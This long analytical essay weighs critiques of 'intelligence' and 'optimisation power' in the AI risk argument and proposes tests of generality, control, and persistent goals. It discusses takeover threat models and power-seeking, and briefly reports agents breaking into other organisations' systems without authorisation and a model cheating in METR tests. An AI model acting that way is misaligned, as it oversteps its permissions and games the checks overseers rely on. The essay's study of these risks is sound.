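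A correlation of 0.72 leaves a lot of variation. Students who score two standard deviations above average in mathematics (the top 2 or 3%) will average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on the verbal test (roughly the top 7 or 8%). Alexander gives the example of Kasparov, whose IQ score of 135 is much less exceptional than his chess but still in the 99th percentile.

The best answer to Alexander is that correlations among people may not hold among machines. One participant in a LessWrong discussion argued that human abilities rise and fall together largely because humans share a design. Nearly everyone has working vision, long-term memory and language. Alexander's own explanations for the correlations include schooling, health and exposure to lead, which also affect many abilities at once. He extends the claim beyond people, saying that people, animals or artefacts that are better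 at SAT mathematics seem generally to be better at the verbal test too. Kelly's calculator is a counterexample, because it beats everyone at arithmetic but cannot read.

A defender of Alexander conceded that AI systems have no such common factor, with one large exception, the amount of computation. Every part of a brain uses the same kind of neuron, so a better neuron improves many abilities, and more computing power might do the same for a neural network. On this view, the correlation between abilities needs to hold only among systems built in similar ways. The calculator would then be irrelevant to forecasts about language models, which would depend on whether those models' abilities rise together.

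Alexander also draws evidence from the history of AI. In the 2000s and 2010s, he recalls, many researchers mocked the idea of simply adding more intelligence, comparing it to building a car out of horsepower instead of pistons. OpenAI then had great success by training larger networks on more data, without drawing much on linguistics. The computer scientist Richard Sutton calls it the "bitter lesson" that adding computing power and data usually works better than programming in human understanding. This is good evidence that one procedure can improve many abilities, but it does not show that those abilities can be measured on a single scale.

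Alexander claims only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea. He compares it to a box of steroids with a tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can take the steroids and become stronger, and nobody needs a philosophical theory of strength to understand this.

### Bodies, tools and schooling

Chollet, an AI researcher, rejected the idea that a brain has intelligence by itself. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he imagined a human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, and doubted that it would survive more than a few days. He argued that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. He concluded that a single mind cannot design a much better one by thinking hard, because such work takes a whole civilisation and advances only as fast as that civilisation does.

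He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorems about search methods. Yudkowsky replied the same year that the theorems have little bearing on our world, because they average over every conceivable world, including vast numbers with no order at all, while people and machines face a single, highly ordered world. A mind that is good at finding that order can therefore do well on many problems. This seems right, although it does not show how many problems such a mind could do well on.

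Chollet has a better point about tools. In "Is intelligence a meaningful concept?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over thirty years and chimpanzees won none, and infer that something about human brains makes the difference. Chollet could answer that a chemist who had grown up without schools, colleagues or laboratories would not have won either. But chimpanzees that psychologists raised in human homes did not learn to hold a conversation, so the brain matters as well as the upbringing.

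Even if ability depends on tools, that protects people only if machines cannot use those tools. A person takes twenty years to absorb a small part of human knowledge, whereas developers can train a model on a large share of the world's writing and then connect it to software, money and people. Changing the harness greatly improved Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. This supports Chollet's view that ability depends on surroundings, but it also shows how quickly people can change a machine's surroundings.

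Chollet's later work makes it hard to count him among people who deny that intelligence is real. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. He designed the first ARC test to measure this and later co-founded ARC Prize. The definition still emphasises a range of tasks, but treats intelligence as something researchers can compare across systems.

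### Traits too vague to fear

Rao, a writer on technology, makes the most sweeping denial in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. He accepts that drones can kill people and that trading programs can lose billions, and he would manage these dangers with ordinary engineering. But he rejects "special" fears of a superintelligent machine as nonsense, like the fear of ghosts. He calls "general intelligence", "intentionality" and "consciousness" pseudo-traits, terms that describe something real, but so badly that nothing useful follows from them. He compares planning for superintelligence to preparing for a sea voyage with an old map that shows dragons, since the preparations might help against real dangers, but only by accident.

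He particularly objects to inferring a trait from something easy to count. If a program looks 30 moves ahead in Go and a person looks two, people conclude that the program has more intelligence and that a later program will have still more. He says that a printed bus timetable thinks 1,000 moves ahead and is "smarter" than anyone who cannot memorise it.

Rao thinks a special fear of a machine makes sense only if there is "something it is like to be" that machine, the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase for having experiences, and if those experiences give it a better grasp of reality than ours in some respect. He is willing to suppose that a computer built like a salamander's brain could have experiences. He denies that models trained on the internet could, because text and images are not a world with distances, objects and a boundary between oneself and everything else. He thinks a robot with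 a body would be a more promising start, but that it is about as likely to become a special danger as ghosts are to turn out to be real.

He was writing about GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. A later model such as Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. That is somewhat closer to the contact with a world that he asks for, though the games are very small worlds.

A reader asked Rao about a robot that could plan, invent and recover from failed plans. The reader wanted to know whether Rao believed that nobody would ever build it, that it would not want to crush humanity, or that it would be unable to. Rao spends most of his essay on whether a machine could have experiences, but never explains why a machine without them could not plan, invent and recover from failed plans.

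Yudkowsky and Soares answer the complaint about vagueness by pointing out that a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry. Fire also burned people in the eighteenth century, when many chemists explained it by phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, so a bad theory of something does not protect people from it. But someone in a forest fire can see the flames, whereas the machine that Yudkowsky and Soares fear has not been built. Their reply shows that an undefined thing can do harm, but not that this machine will be built. To predict that, they have to say which observed ability will grow and why.

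### Generality, goals and power

Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, divides the case for AI catastrophe into parts that he thinks people wrongly combine. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) introduced an early version of his argument. The *Journal of Cyber Policy* published the argument as *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), with a subtitle that calls AGI an "illusion". AGI usually means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.

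He identifies three fallacies: that a machine could have a general intelligence like ours, that it would have human-like goals and an urge for self-preservation, and that superior calculation would bring it power over resources and institutions. Each belief could be false while the others were true. For example, a machine might be able to answer any question without having goals of its own, and one that did have goals might lack the resources to pursue them.

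Separating these beliefs is useful because people often count evidence for one as evidence for all three. But showing that they are separate does not make the combination unlikely. A company that wants a machine to run a long project will probably look for broad ability, persistence in the task, and access to money and computers, and it would combine them deliberately, without any confusion about human nature.

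Pinker also finds it strange to suppose that engineers would give an AI a single goal and build it to pursue that goal monomaniacally. He says that only a "clueless engineer" would think it natural to make a machine that maximises its own power. One reader replied with an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A machine built to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might seize other computers for the calculation even if nobody had given it power as a goal. This answers Pinker's point about power, but the example still depends on a machine that pursues one job without regard to anything else, which Pinker doubts engineers would build.

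### The substitution argument

Defenders of the risk argument can reply to several of these critics at once by giving up the disputed word. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The argument for AI risk needs only a machine that can steer outcomes better than people can, in the matters that decide who controls the future.
2. People can describe that capacity without the word "intelligence".
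3. Therefore, the argument still stands if intelligence is not real.

The first premise is plausible as an account of what would make a machine dangerous. One of Rao's readers imagined a computer that performs 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ operations to simulate how different robot designs would affect the world, then picks the design whose effects come closest to a target. The computer understands nothing and has no experiences. People would still lose some control over the future once they saw the design, because the search would also have favoured designs that persuade people to build them. The same reader pointed out that evolution doesn't think but has repeatedly produced viruses that disrupt civilisation.

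The reader then conceded that nobody has that much computing power, so a real machine would have to narrow the search by ruling out most designs without trying them. The reader called this ability intelligence. Avoiding the word "intelligence" therefore works better for explaining why such a machine would be dangerous than for explaining why anyone should expect one. A critic who doubts that engineers can build a machine that narrows the search well enough, in enough different fields, can also state that doubt without the word.

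The second premise is true, because Yudkowsky's formula uses outcomes, a ranking and a baseline without referring to a mind. But replacing "intelligence" with "optimisation power" makes little difference for Yudkowsky and Soares, because they already define intelligence as predicting and steering.

The conclusion follows only if the critic objects to the word "intelligence" or its associations. Someone who denies that ghosts exist will still deny it if they are called "post-mortem presences". If a critic's reasons apply equally to steering, a defender who talks about steering instead of intelligence still has to answer them.

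Several of these denials don't carry over to optimisation power. A chess program can beat a person without experiencing anything, so Rao's demand for experience has no obvious bearing on whether a machine can steer. Kelly may be right that only something like living tissue will think in a very human way at a reasonable cost, but a machine that steered in an inhuman way would still satisfy the first premise. IQ tests compare people with each other, so rejecting them entirely would not affect the measure in bits. For the same reason, we don't need Alexander's figure of 0.72 to make sense of a comparison between a machine and humanity.

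Rao partly anticipates the substitution. He says in passing that optimisation theory, including the theory of preference orderings, is a nonsensical way to describe the behaviour of beings with experiences, but he leaves the argument for another occasion. As he words it, this rejection doesn't cover machines without experiences, and he regards GPT-3 as one of these. He also accepts that a thermostat has a simple "intentionality" that people can describe sensibly, so by his own account it makes sense to say that some machines steer. He could still deny that anything connects a thermostat to a machine that outmanoeuvres a government.

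The concept of steering also excludes his example of the bus timetable, because the timetable will list the same moves after a bridge has closed.

### The same denials in new words

Kelly's five heresies provide a convenient test because each is a separate claim. The table restates them with "steering" in place of "intelligence".

| Kelly's claim | The same claim about steering | Does it still count against the risk argument? |
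|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is not a single dimension | Skill at steering is not a single dimension | Yes, unless the machine is better in every dimension that matters |
| Neither humans nor AIs have general-purpose minds | Neither can steer everything | Yes, if the machine lacks something it needs to take control |
| Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials | Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human ways of steering | No, because other ways would do |
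| No dimension of intelligence is infinite | No kind of steering is unlimited | Only if the limit is close to what humanity can do |
| Intelligence is only one factor in progress | Good plans are only one factor in steering | Yes, as a doubt about whether the machine could get the other factors |

The lack of a single scale is as much a problem for optimisation power as it is for intelligence. Scoring a squirrel and an octopus in bits would not settle whether finding acorns or catching crabs counts for more.

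The objection that ability does not transfer between domains still applies when "intelligence" is replaced with "optimisation power". Rao complains that people treat success at Go, a game with complete and fixed rules, as evidence of a general trait. AlphaGo Zero has enormous optimisation power on the Go board, but that supports no conclusion about how it would do in a negotiation. If anything, the new phrase makes the mistake easier to make, because "power" suggests something that works everywhere.

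Kelly's last heresy rejects "thinkism", his word for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that experiments on living cells take days, months or years however clever the experimenter is. He accepts that AI could greatly speed up science but denies that discoveries would be instant. A critic can therefore accept that a machine is very intelligent and still deny that it could achieve much.

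The critic cannot say this about optimisation power, because it measures what a system achieves. A brilliant machine locked in a room with no collider, money or human help has little of it while confined there. So the critic has to deny instead that the machine would have much optimisation power.

Replacing intelligence with optimisation power moves the difficulty from one part of the risk argument to another. The argument's last step is that the stronger side gets its way when a machine and humanity conflict. If "stronger" means more intelligent, the step is doubtful, because clever people often lose to rich or well-armed ones. If it means having more optimisation power, in the conflict itself and against resistance, the step is close to true by definition. But the first step, that people will probably build such a machine, then becomes harder to support. Good results in mathematics or programming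 are evidence of intelligence in some sense, but they are weaker evidence that a machine could steer the world against opposition, which also takes money, equipment and people who cooperate.

A defender can try to fill the gap by arguing that a clever enough machine would obtain these things, but that claim needs its own argument, as Hanson's question about how optimisation power differs from wealth shows. The defender cannot support the first step with evidence about intelligence and the last with a definition of optimisation power, because the two steps would then be about different things.

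### A goal in the name

Some participants in LessWrong discussions thought the substitution made matters worse. One objected that the name "really powerful optimization process" assumed the conclusion, and compared it to settling whether the Moon is made of Gouda by proposing to call it the Giant Heavenly Gouda Ball.

Another participant said the name "optimisation process" suggests something that changes its surroundings to reach a result fixed from the start. He thought this fits the machine in the risk argument but not nearly everything people normally call intelligent. Humanity, for example, is not working towards a result that the ancient Egyptians chose. A program that designs aircraft wings optimises a number inside a simulation of airflow, and does nothing to real wings or to anyone who might turn the simulation off. To improve a real wing, a machine would need a model of the outside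 world and a goal that refers to that world rather than to the simulation, and he thought such a goal would be very hard to specify.

He also imagined two agents that run the same program and both want to leave the world as it would have been without them. One has a faster processor, so it considers more options and finds a way to do its job with fewer side effects. The more capable agent therefore changes its surroundings less, which is a fair objection to judging optimisation by the size of an effect. Yudkowsky's measure avoids this objection, because the faster agent reaches a better outcome on an ordering that ranks side effects low, and so scores at least as high.

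One participant answered the charge that "optimisation power" assumes the conclusion by pointing out that "intelligence" also brings in an assumption, because it makes people picture a human mind. Both sides seem to be right, since "optimisation power" avoids that picture but suggests a fixed goal.

How much this matters depends on how people use the term. Scoring an outcome in bits requires an ordering of outcomes, but the scorer can supply it, and the score does not imply that the system has a goal. Nor does the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem show that a system's goal is simple. One of Hanania's readers noted that even if an AI has coherent preferences, the function it maximises could be as complicated as whatever a person cares about. Rewarding one simple quantity in training does not guarantee that the trained system will pursue that quantity, just as evolution did not make people try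 to have as many descendants as possible.

To show that a machine will gather resources and resist being switched off, a defender of the risk argument needs more than a score for optimisation power. The machine must also pursue some outcome in the world for long enough that resources and survival are useful. An assistant that completes one short task and stops may have a lot of optimisation power while it works, but little reason to keep running afterwards. The defender therefore has to show that people will build machines with longer-lasting aims or give them tasks that never end.

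## The disagreement the critics would need to state

Imagine two forecasters, Clara and Tom, who assign the same probability to every event they can think of involving future AI systems. For example, both think there is a 20% chance that an AI will be managing a large company by 2035, and a 3% chance that one will take over a data centre and hold it for a week. Clara believes that optimisation power is a real property, while Tom believes that it is a fiction and that there are only particular machines doing particular things.

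If Clara and Tom expect the same future, care equally about what might happen, and agree about what AI systems would do under different policies, they will accept the same bets, pay the same for insurance and support the same safety rules. The agreement about policies is needed because if Clara thought a ban on large data centres would halve the risk and Tom thought it would do nothing, they could expect the same future and still vote differently. If they agree about all of this, their dispute is about words, or perhaps metaphysics. Someone convinced that Tom was right would have no reason to feel safer, because Tom is as worried as Clara.

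Tom's denial could still affect how he makes new forecasts. Suppose a company announces a model that has set a programming record, and nobody has tested it on anything else. Clara raises her estimate of how well it could plan a fraud, while Tom leaves his unchanged. A test could settle their disagreement, which they could have had without mentioning optimisation power.

A critic whose denial bears on the risk therefore has to expect something different from what the defender expects. Replacing "intelligence" with "optimisation power" left several of the critics' objections standing, and it is easier to see what they amount to if the argument uses neither term. It then depends on four claims:

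1. An AI system's success on some tasks predicts its success on others, including tasks that nobody has tested.
2. On tasks with large consequences, the performance of AI systems does not stop near the human level.
3. A system that succeeds at such tasks can turn its success into control over money, equipment and people, even when others oppose it.
4. AI systems pursue ends persistently enough for this to matter.

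The argument also still requires ends that people would reject. If each of the four claims has a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 24%. A critic can therefore lower the estimated risk a lot by casting doubt on one claim, but would have to be almost certain that the claim was false to dismiss the risk.

### Whether success carries over to other tasks

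AI models that do well on one test mostly do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, and found a median correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks. The correlation was only a little weaker for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) than for those in the same category (0.79).

Epoch AI relies on this agreement for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a curve that converts a model's position on the scale into an expected score. The index correlates well with the benchmarks, but this is weak evidence for a single underlying ability because Epoch calculates the index from those same benchmarks.

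Factor analysis checks this more directly by looking for a few hidden quantities that could account for the correlations among many scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. In a similar analysis of 14 models and 950 metrics in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), the largest component accounted for 80% of the variation and the next largest for 5%. For comparison, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60% as typical for the general factor in human test scores. Correlated abilities are therefore not unique to humans, although language models share much of their design with one another, as humans do.

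Critics such as Kelly and Pinker, who deny that intelligence is a single quantity, could best reply that these correlations mostly reflect when the models were released. A car built in 2025 is faster, safer and more economical than one built in 1925, so these qualities rise together across a century of cars, but the fastest cars built in 2025 are seldom the most economical. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

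Krakauer found some support for this reply. On four tests, one component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend. The older tests had also become so easy that leading models got nearly the same scores, which by itself could weaken the correlations.

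The best evidence on the effect of release date comes from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which analysed 96 model configurations (each a model with a particular reasoning setting) from a July 2026 leaderboard. All of them had scores on the twelve chosen benchmarks. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and it closely tracked the models' release dates. After Zhu removed the effect of release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, though the data are also compatible with no fall or a fall of more than 30 percentage points. The best estimate is that abilities are still correlated among models released at around the same time, but less strongly than the raw figures suggest.

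Zhu also tested prediction, which matters more for the risk argument than the number of factors. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that take many steps with software tools. Zhu hid the scores on one of these at a time and tried to predict them. Using only the models' release dates and scale reduced squared errors by 46% compared with guessing the average every time. Using a model's average score on the other eleven benchmarks reduced them by 77%, so test results contain substantial information that release date and scale do not. Describing each model by three factors instead of one average raised the reduction to 81%, though the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods.

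That small improvement is consistent with Kelly's view that there are several dimensions. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tentatively identifies one, on which high-scoring models are strong at tasks that require acting over many steps but weak at vision and mathematics. Even so, one general score predicts most of the differences between models, so "intelligence isn't one thing" can be true but make little difference to forecasts.

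These studies are less informative about untested tasks. None of them measured, for example, how well a model negotiates with someone who distrusts it. When Zhu predicted one of the four work-like benchmarks, the other three were still among the predictors, and Zhu says withholding all four would have been a sharper test. Developers also try to raise their models' scores on popular benchmarks, so models may improve together on whatever developers measure while staying poor at everything else.

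A correlation between models also does not show how any model compares with a person. GPT-5.6 Sol could complete some software tasks that take a person many hours, but it did poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, which nobody could have inferred from its software results. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the same games a few months later, which suggests that such a gap can close quickly.

Some critics, such as Chollet, rely on the "no free lunch" theorems instead of data. For example, suppose each of three days is either wet or dry, and someone has to predict the third day from the first two. The rule "same as yesterday" is right for four of the eight possible sequences, and so is "opposite of yesterday", so neither rule is better if all eight sequences are equally likely. In most places, however, wet days tend to follow wet days, so "same as yesterday" is right more often.

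The blogger Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the misuse of these theorems to a creationist argument. Creationists calculate the tiny chance that a working protein would assemble at random, but ignore that working proteins resemble each other. The proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% similar, so one could have evolved from the other. Gyges finds the same mistake in a 2024 paper by van Rooij and others, who argued that no machine could feasibly learn human-like intelligence from data because even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. The same reasoning would also rule out autocorrect on a phone. How far success on one task carries over to another depends on how much the tasks have in common, which the theorems don't specify.

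A fair test would use only models released within the same three months. Forecasters would see only each model's scores in programming and mathematics, and would predict its results in another kind of work, such as negotiation. Accurate predictions would be strong evidence against Kelly and Pinker's view. If the predictions were no better than guesses, defenders of the risk argument could no longer treat progress in programming as a sign of what a model could do in a conflict.

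### Whether people are already near the limit

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can far surpass people in the areas that matter most. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe superintelligence as usually conceived as incoherent. They also make a falsifiable prediction, which they repeat in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, who may work in teams and use simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

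They expect this because they think forecasting is unlike chess, where more calculation keeps finding better moves. Suppose the available evidence supports a 70% chance for each of many events. Forecasters often grade themselves by the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who uses the evidence perfectly says 70% every time and has an average error of 0.21. A team that says 65% has an average error of 0.2125. A machine could therefore improve on the team by only about 1%, because nearly all the error comes from the uncertainty of the events.

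Better evidence would lower that limit. If new polls showed that half of the events had a 90% chance and the other half 50%, the lowest possible average error would fall to 0.17. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but expect people to use the new data too. Scott Alexander replied that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savannah to have produced the best possible forecasters. They answered that their view of human ability was never based on biology, because people owe most of their abilities to their tools, including AI.

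This answer is fair, but it makes the prediction depend on which tools count as simple. A team that copies an AI's forecasts will do as well as the AI, but this would not show that people were keeping up. The comparison is informative only if the organisers decide in advance which tools the team may use.

Other writers also expect limits. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that even unlimited cognitive ability would not bring unlimited skill at predicting what a human brain will do. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that people already do some tasks nearly as well as possible. No machine can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and forks may already provide 95% of the value they could. But she guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement overall, especially in contests against an opponent, in work that proceeds only as fast as someone can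 think, and in tasks such as arithmetic, where people use very inefficient methods. Designing weapons and breaking into computers seem closer to these tasks than to forks, so a limit on election forecasts would be only slightly reassuring.

Even a limit close to the human level might not protect people. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a LessWrong essay, argues that an AI could take control by making slightly more reliable decisions than its opponents. In the video game Dota 2, which the essay uses as an illustration, a player who gains 1,500 rating points roughly triples his team's odds of winning. Going from an average rating of 2,000 to the top rating of about 14,000 takes eight such gains, which raises even odds to about 6,561 to 1. Small advantages can also add up, since a side that wins 55% of the time has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 games.

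The illustration assumes that the loser can always play again. If people would shut an AI down the first time it lost, it would need to win every game, and with a 55% chance of winning each one, its chance of winning ten in a row is about 1 in 400. The same arithmetic works against people if they could not recover from a single loss.

The number of AI systems matters as well as how capable each one is. Grace thinks that AI systems slightly more capable in total than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could. Developers can run as many copies of a program as their computers allow, so a critic who relies on AI ability being limited to near the human level also has to say how many copies people will run.

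A contest over several hundred forecasting questions could change minds on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor should give up one of their two predictions if an AI working alone clearly beat the best teams, whose tools had been agreed in advance. An AI that raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers would weaken the general idea of a human limit, but it would not quite refute their prediction about persuasion, because donors may be glad to give. Defenders should become less confident if several generations of models improved greatly at mathematics but made no further progress at forecasting, persuasion or strategy.

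### Whether success brings control

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the risk argument's inference that greater ability brings greater control. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their proposal to split intelligence into "capability and power". By power they mean an ability to change one's surroundings, which is very close to what Yudkowsky means by steering. They deny that a more capable model automatically has more of this power, and that objection doesn't require them to call steering unreal.

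Their guide describes four stages between a new ability and its effects on society. Developers have to turn a model into a product, users have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws then have to change. Each stage can be slow. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising it. Nearly a year after the "thinking" models were released, hardly any ChatGPT users were choosing them. That changed when OpenAI made the switch automatic with GPT-5 in 2025. An AI that improved its own design would still face these delays, because their causes lie outside it.

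In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) similarly criticise writers who treat advanced AI as an alchemist's solvent that will dissolve human institutions. The criticism is justified when someone infers from test scores alone that AI will dissolve governments and markets. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan warns that evaluating a model does not even show whether products built on it are useful.

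However, slow adoption limits only the control that people hand over. A program that breaks into a bank does not have to wait for the bank to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that someone can accept their economic argument without accepting their safety argument. The safety argument is that people can keep AI systems under control without first giving them the right goals, and that this does not seem particularly hard. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that effects that are gradual at first need not stay gradual, and that calling AI a tool underestimates the difficulty of controlling it. Evidence about how quickly companies buy software cannot settle this part of the disagreement.

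Grace gives a different reason to doubt that ability brings control. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his advantage to what millions of other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann working on it. We should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann to do the whole job alone either.

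She also notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. This is weak evidence about machines, because a person has one body and 24 hours a day, whereas an AI could work as thousands of copies. Her point about society is stronger. People may refuse to let AI systems own property, may keep the systems' earnings for themselves and may prefer workers whose motives they understand. But she guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating, so they may need less help from society than Bob does.

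Corporations are the nearest existing comparison. They pursue profit, can do things that no individual can and often seek power, but few people expect them to end human control of the future. Grace uses them to argue that the usual case for AI risk proves too much. Defenders can reply that corporations consist of people, who may refuse orders or report crimes, and who need a habitable planet. As Grace points out, this reply adds a premise to the argument. It also makes the risk depend on how much work AI systems do without people.

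OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. These incidents show that agents can gain access nobody meant to give them, but not that they could keep it once people were trying to remove them.

Security researchers could test this by giving an agent a small budget and some rented computers, then paying a skilled team to take them away. Narayanan and Kapoor should become more worried if each new generation of models kept these resources longer, especially if an agent ended an exercise with more than it started with. Defenders of the optimisation power argument should become less worried if the teams kept recovering everything within hours while the models improved greatly on other tests. The exercise would have to include persuasion and hired help as well as software, since people who resist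 an AI in the real world may face all three.

### Whether AI systems keep pursuing their ends

An AI could be capable of taking control and never try. Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of fixed rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It reliably tidies the house, but it has no tendency to look for new ways of keeping the house tidy or to stop its owner from selling it. She places such systems on a rough spectrum that runs from a thermostat to a machine that would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

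She doubts that customers will want machines that pursue a goal without limit. Employers often prefer people who follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unpredictable ways. If such machines are as dangerous as defenders say, milder versions should also cause expensive trouble, which gives developers a reason to avoid them. Her argument seems right for many jobs, but a company that wants a machine to run a year-long project needs it to recover from setbacks, and competition may push companies to accept more persistence than is good for everyone else.

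Defenders sometimes argue that an inconsistent system would tend to make itself more consistent, because inconsistency wastes opportunities. Grace replies with the example of a machine that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. If it notices that it wavers between oranges and pears, it may decide to value them equally, but its preferences would still be circular. She expects such failures to be less common than improvements, but the example shows that a machine can try to fix its preferences without getting closer to a single goal.

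The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that discussions of AI risk often combine:

- Power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
- A wide range of agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The risk argument needs something like the last of the three claims, and he argues that mathematical theorems about power-seeking have not established it.

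One of these theorems, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, concerns an agent that moves resources between regions of the universe to maximise their total value, as the agent judges it. The agent will take resources from a region it is indifferent to whenever they are useful elsewhere. For example, suppose ten units of electricity can supply either a city or a factory, and the agent values each unit at 2 in the factory. It sends all ten to the factory if it places no value on the city, but none if it values each unit at 3 in the city. The theorem does not establish whether future AI systems will be indifferent to people.

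Another result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concerns agents that keep their options open and avoid being switched off. Thorstad replies that this is much less than seeking control over humanity. He also objects that such theorems assume very little about designers' choices, and that they treat machines as clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand reasons against doing so. He acknowledges that understanding a reason does not guarantee acting on it, but he thinks defenders have to argue that machines would lack the motivation to act on it.

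His criticism of the theorems seems sound, although the risk argument does not need a "wide range" of agents to seek control. One or a few would be enough if nobody could stop them. But a defender who relies on a few has to explain why the other AI systems would not help people resist.

The assumption that the ends would be bad faces a similar objection. Gyges criticises the claim that, because there are so many possible preferences, a powerful AI's are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours. Developers start from existing models and train them on text full of information about people, rather than picking a machine at random from all possible machines. Grace compares this to generating pictures of faces. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but a program trained on photographs almost never does. Both arguments are persuasive against the idea that a harmful result is almost certain.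 They do not settle whether ordinary training errors would be small enough to avoid one, since a machine can understand what people want and still pursue something else.

Recent tests offer some evidence about persistence within single tasks. The models that Everitt and colleagues tested often did not make full use of their abilities, which supports Grace's picture of half-hearted machines. Sol often cheated in METR's tests, which suggests that newer models may pursue a result in ways their developers have forbidden. Neither finding concerns aims that last for months or continue after the task is over.

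Grace expects that if the pressure towards strongly goal-directed machines were weak, companies that wanted to build systems without goals would have no trouble doing so, and nobody would find a system making its own preferences more consistent. Seeing the opposite should make her more worried. Researchers could also give an agent a long project, cancel it halfway and leave the agent with unused money and computing time. If agents regularly returned to the cancelled project, or hid resources to continue it, that would be strong evidence against critics who expect AI systems to behave like ordinary tools. Defenders would have to lower their estimate of the risk if agents doing year-long jobs dropped their old aims whenever their instructions changed, even when they had good opportunities to continue unnoticed.

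### Slogans as testable claims

The table restates common slogans, including one that defenders use, as claims that could turn out to be false.

| Slogan | Testable claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Intelligence isn't one thing" | Among models released at about the same time, scores on familiar tests do not predict success at a kind of work left out of those tests | Accurate predictions for negotiation from scores in programming and mathematics |
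| "Nothing can be much smarter than us" | Trained teams with simple tools will stay level with AI at forecasting, persuasion and strategy | An AI that clearly and repeatedly beats the best teams under rules agreed in advance |
| "Being clever isn't the same as being powerful" | Better models will not hold more money or equipment against people who try to take it away | Each generation of agents holding out longer against skilled opponents |
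| "We can always switch it off" | People will notice an agent acting without permission and remove all its copies before it does serious harm | An agent that keeps running somewhere after a determined attempt to remove it |
| "It's just tools" | AI systems will abandon an aim when their instructions change, even if they could continue unnoticed | Agents that secretly continue cancelled projects |
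| "It doesn't want anything" | Assuming that a system has a goal will not improve predictions of what it does after a setback | A system that finds new routes to the same result whenever people block the old one |
| "A smarter mind will always find a way" | Better performance on tests will reliably bring more success against opposition | Large improvements on tests with no improvement against skilled defenders |
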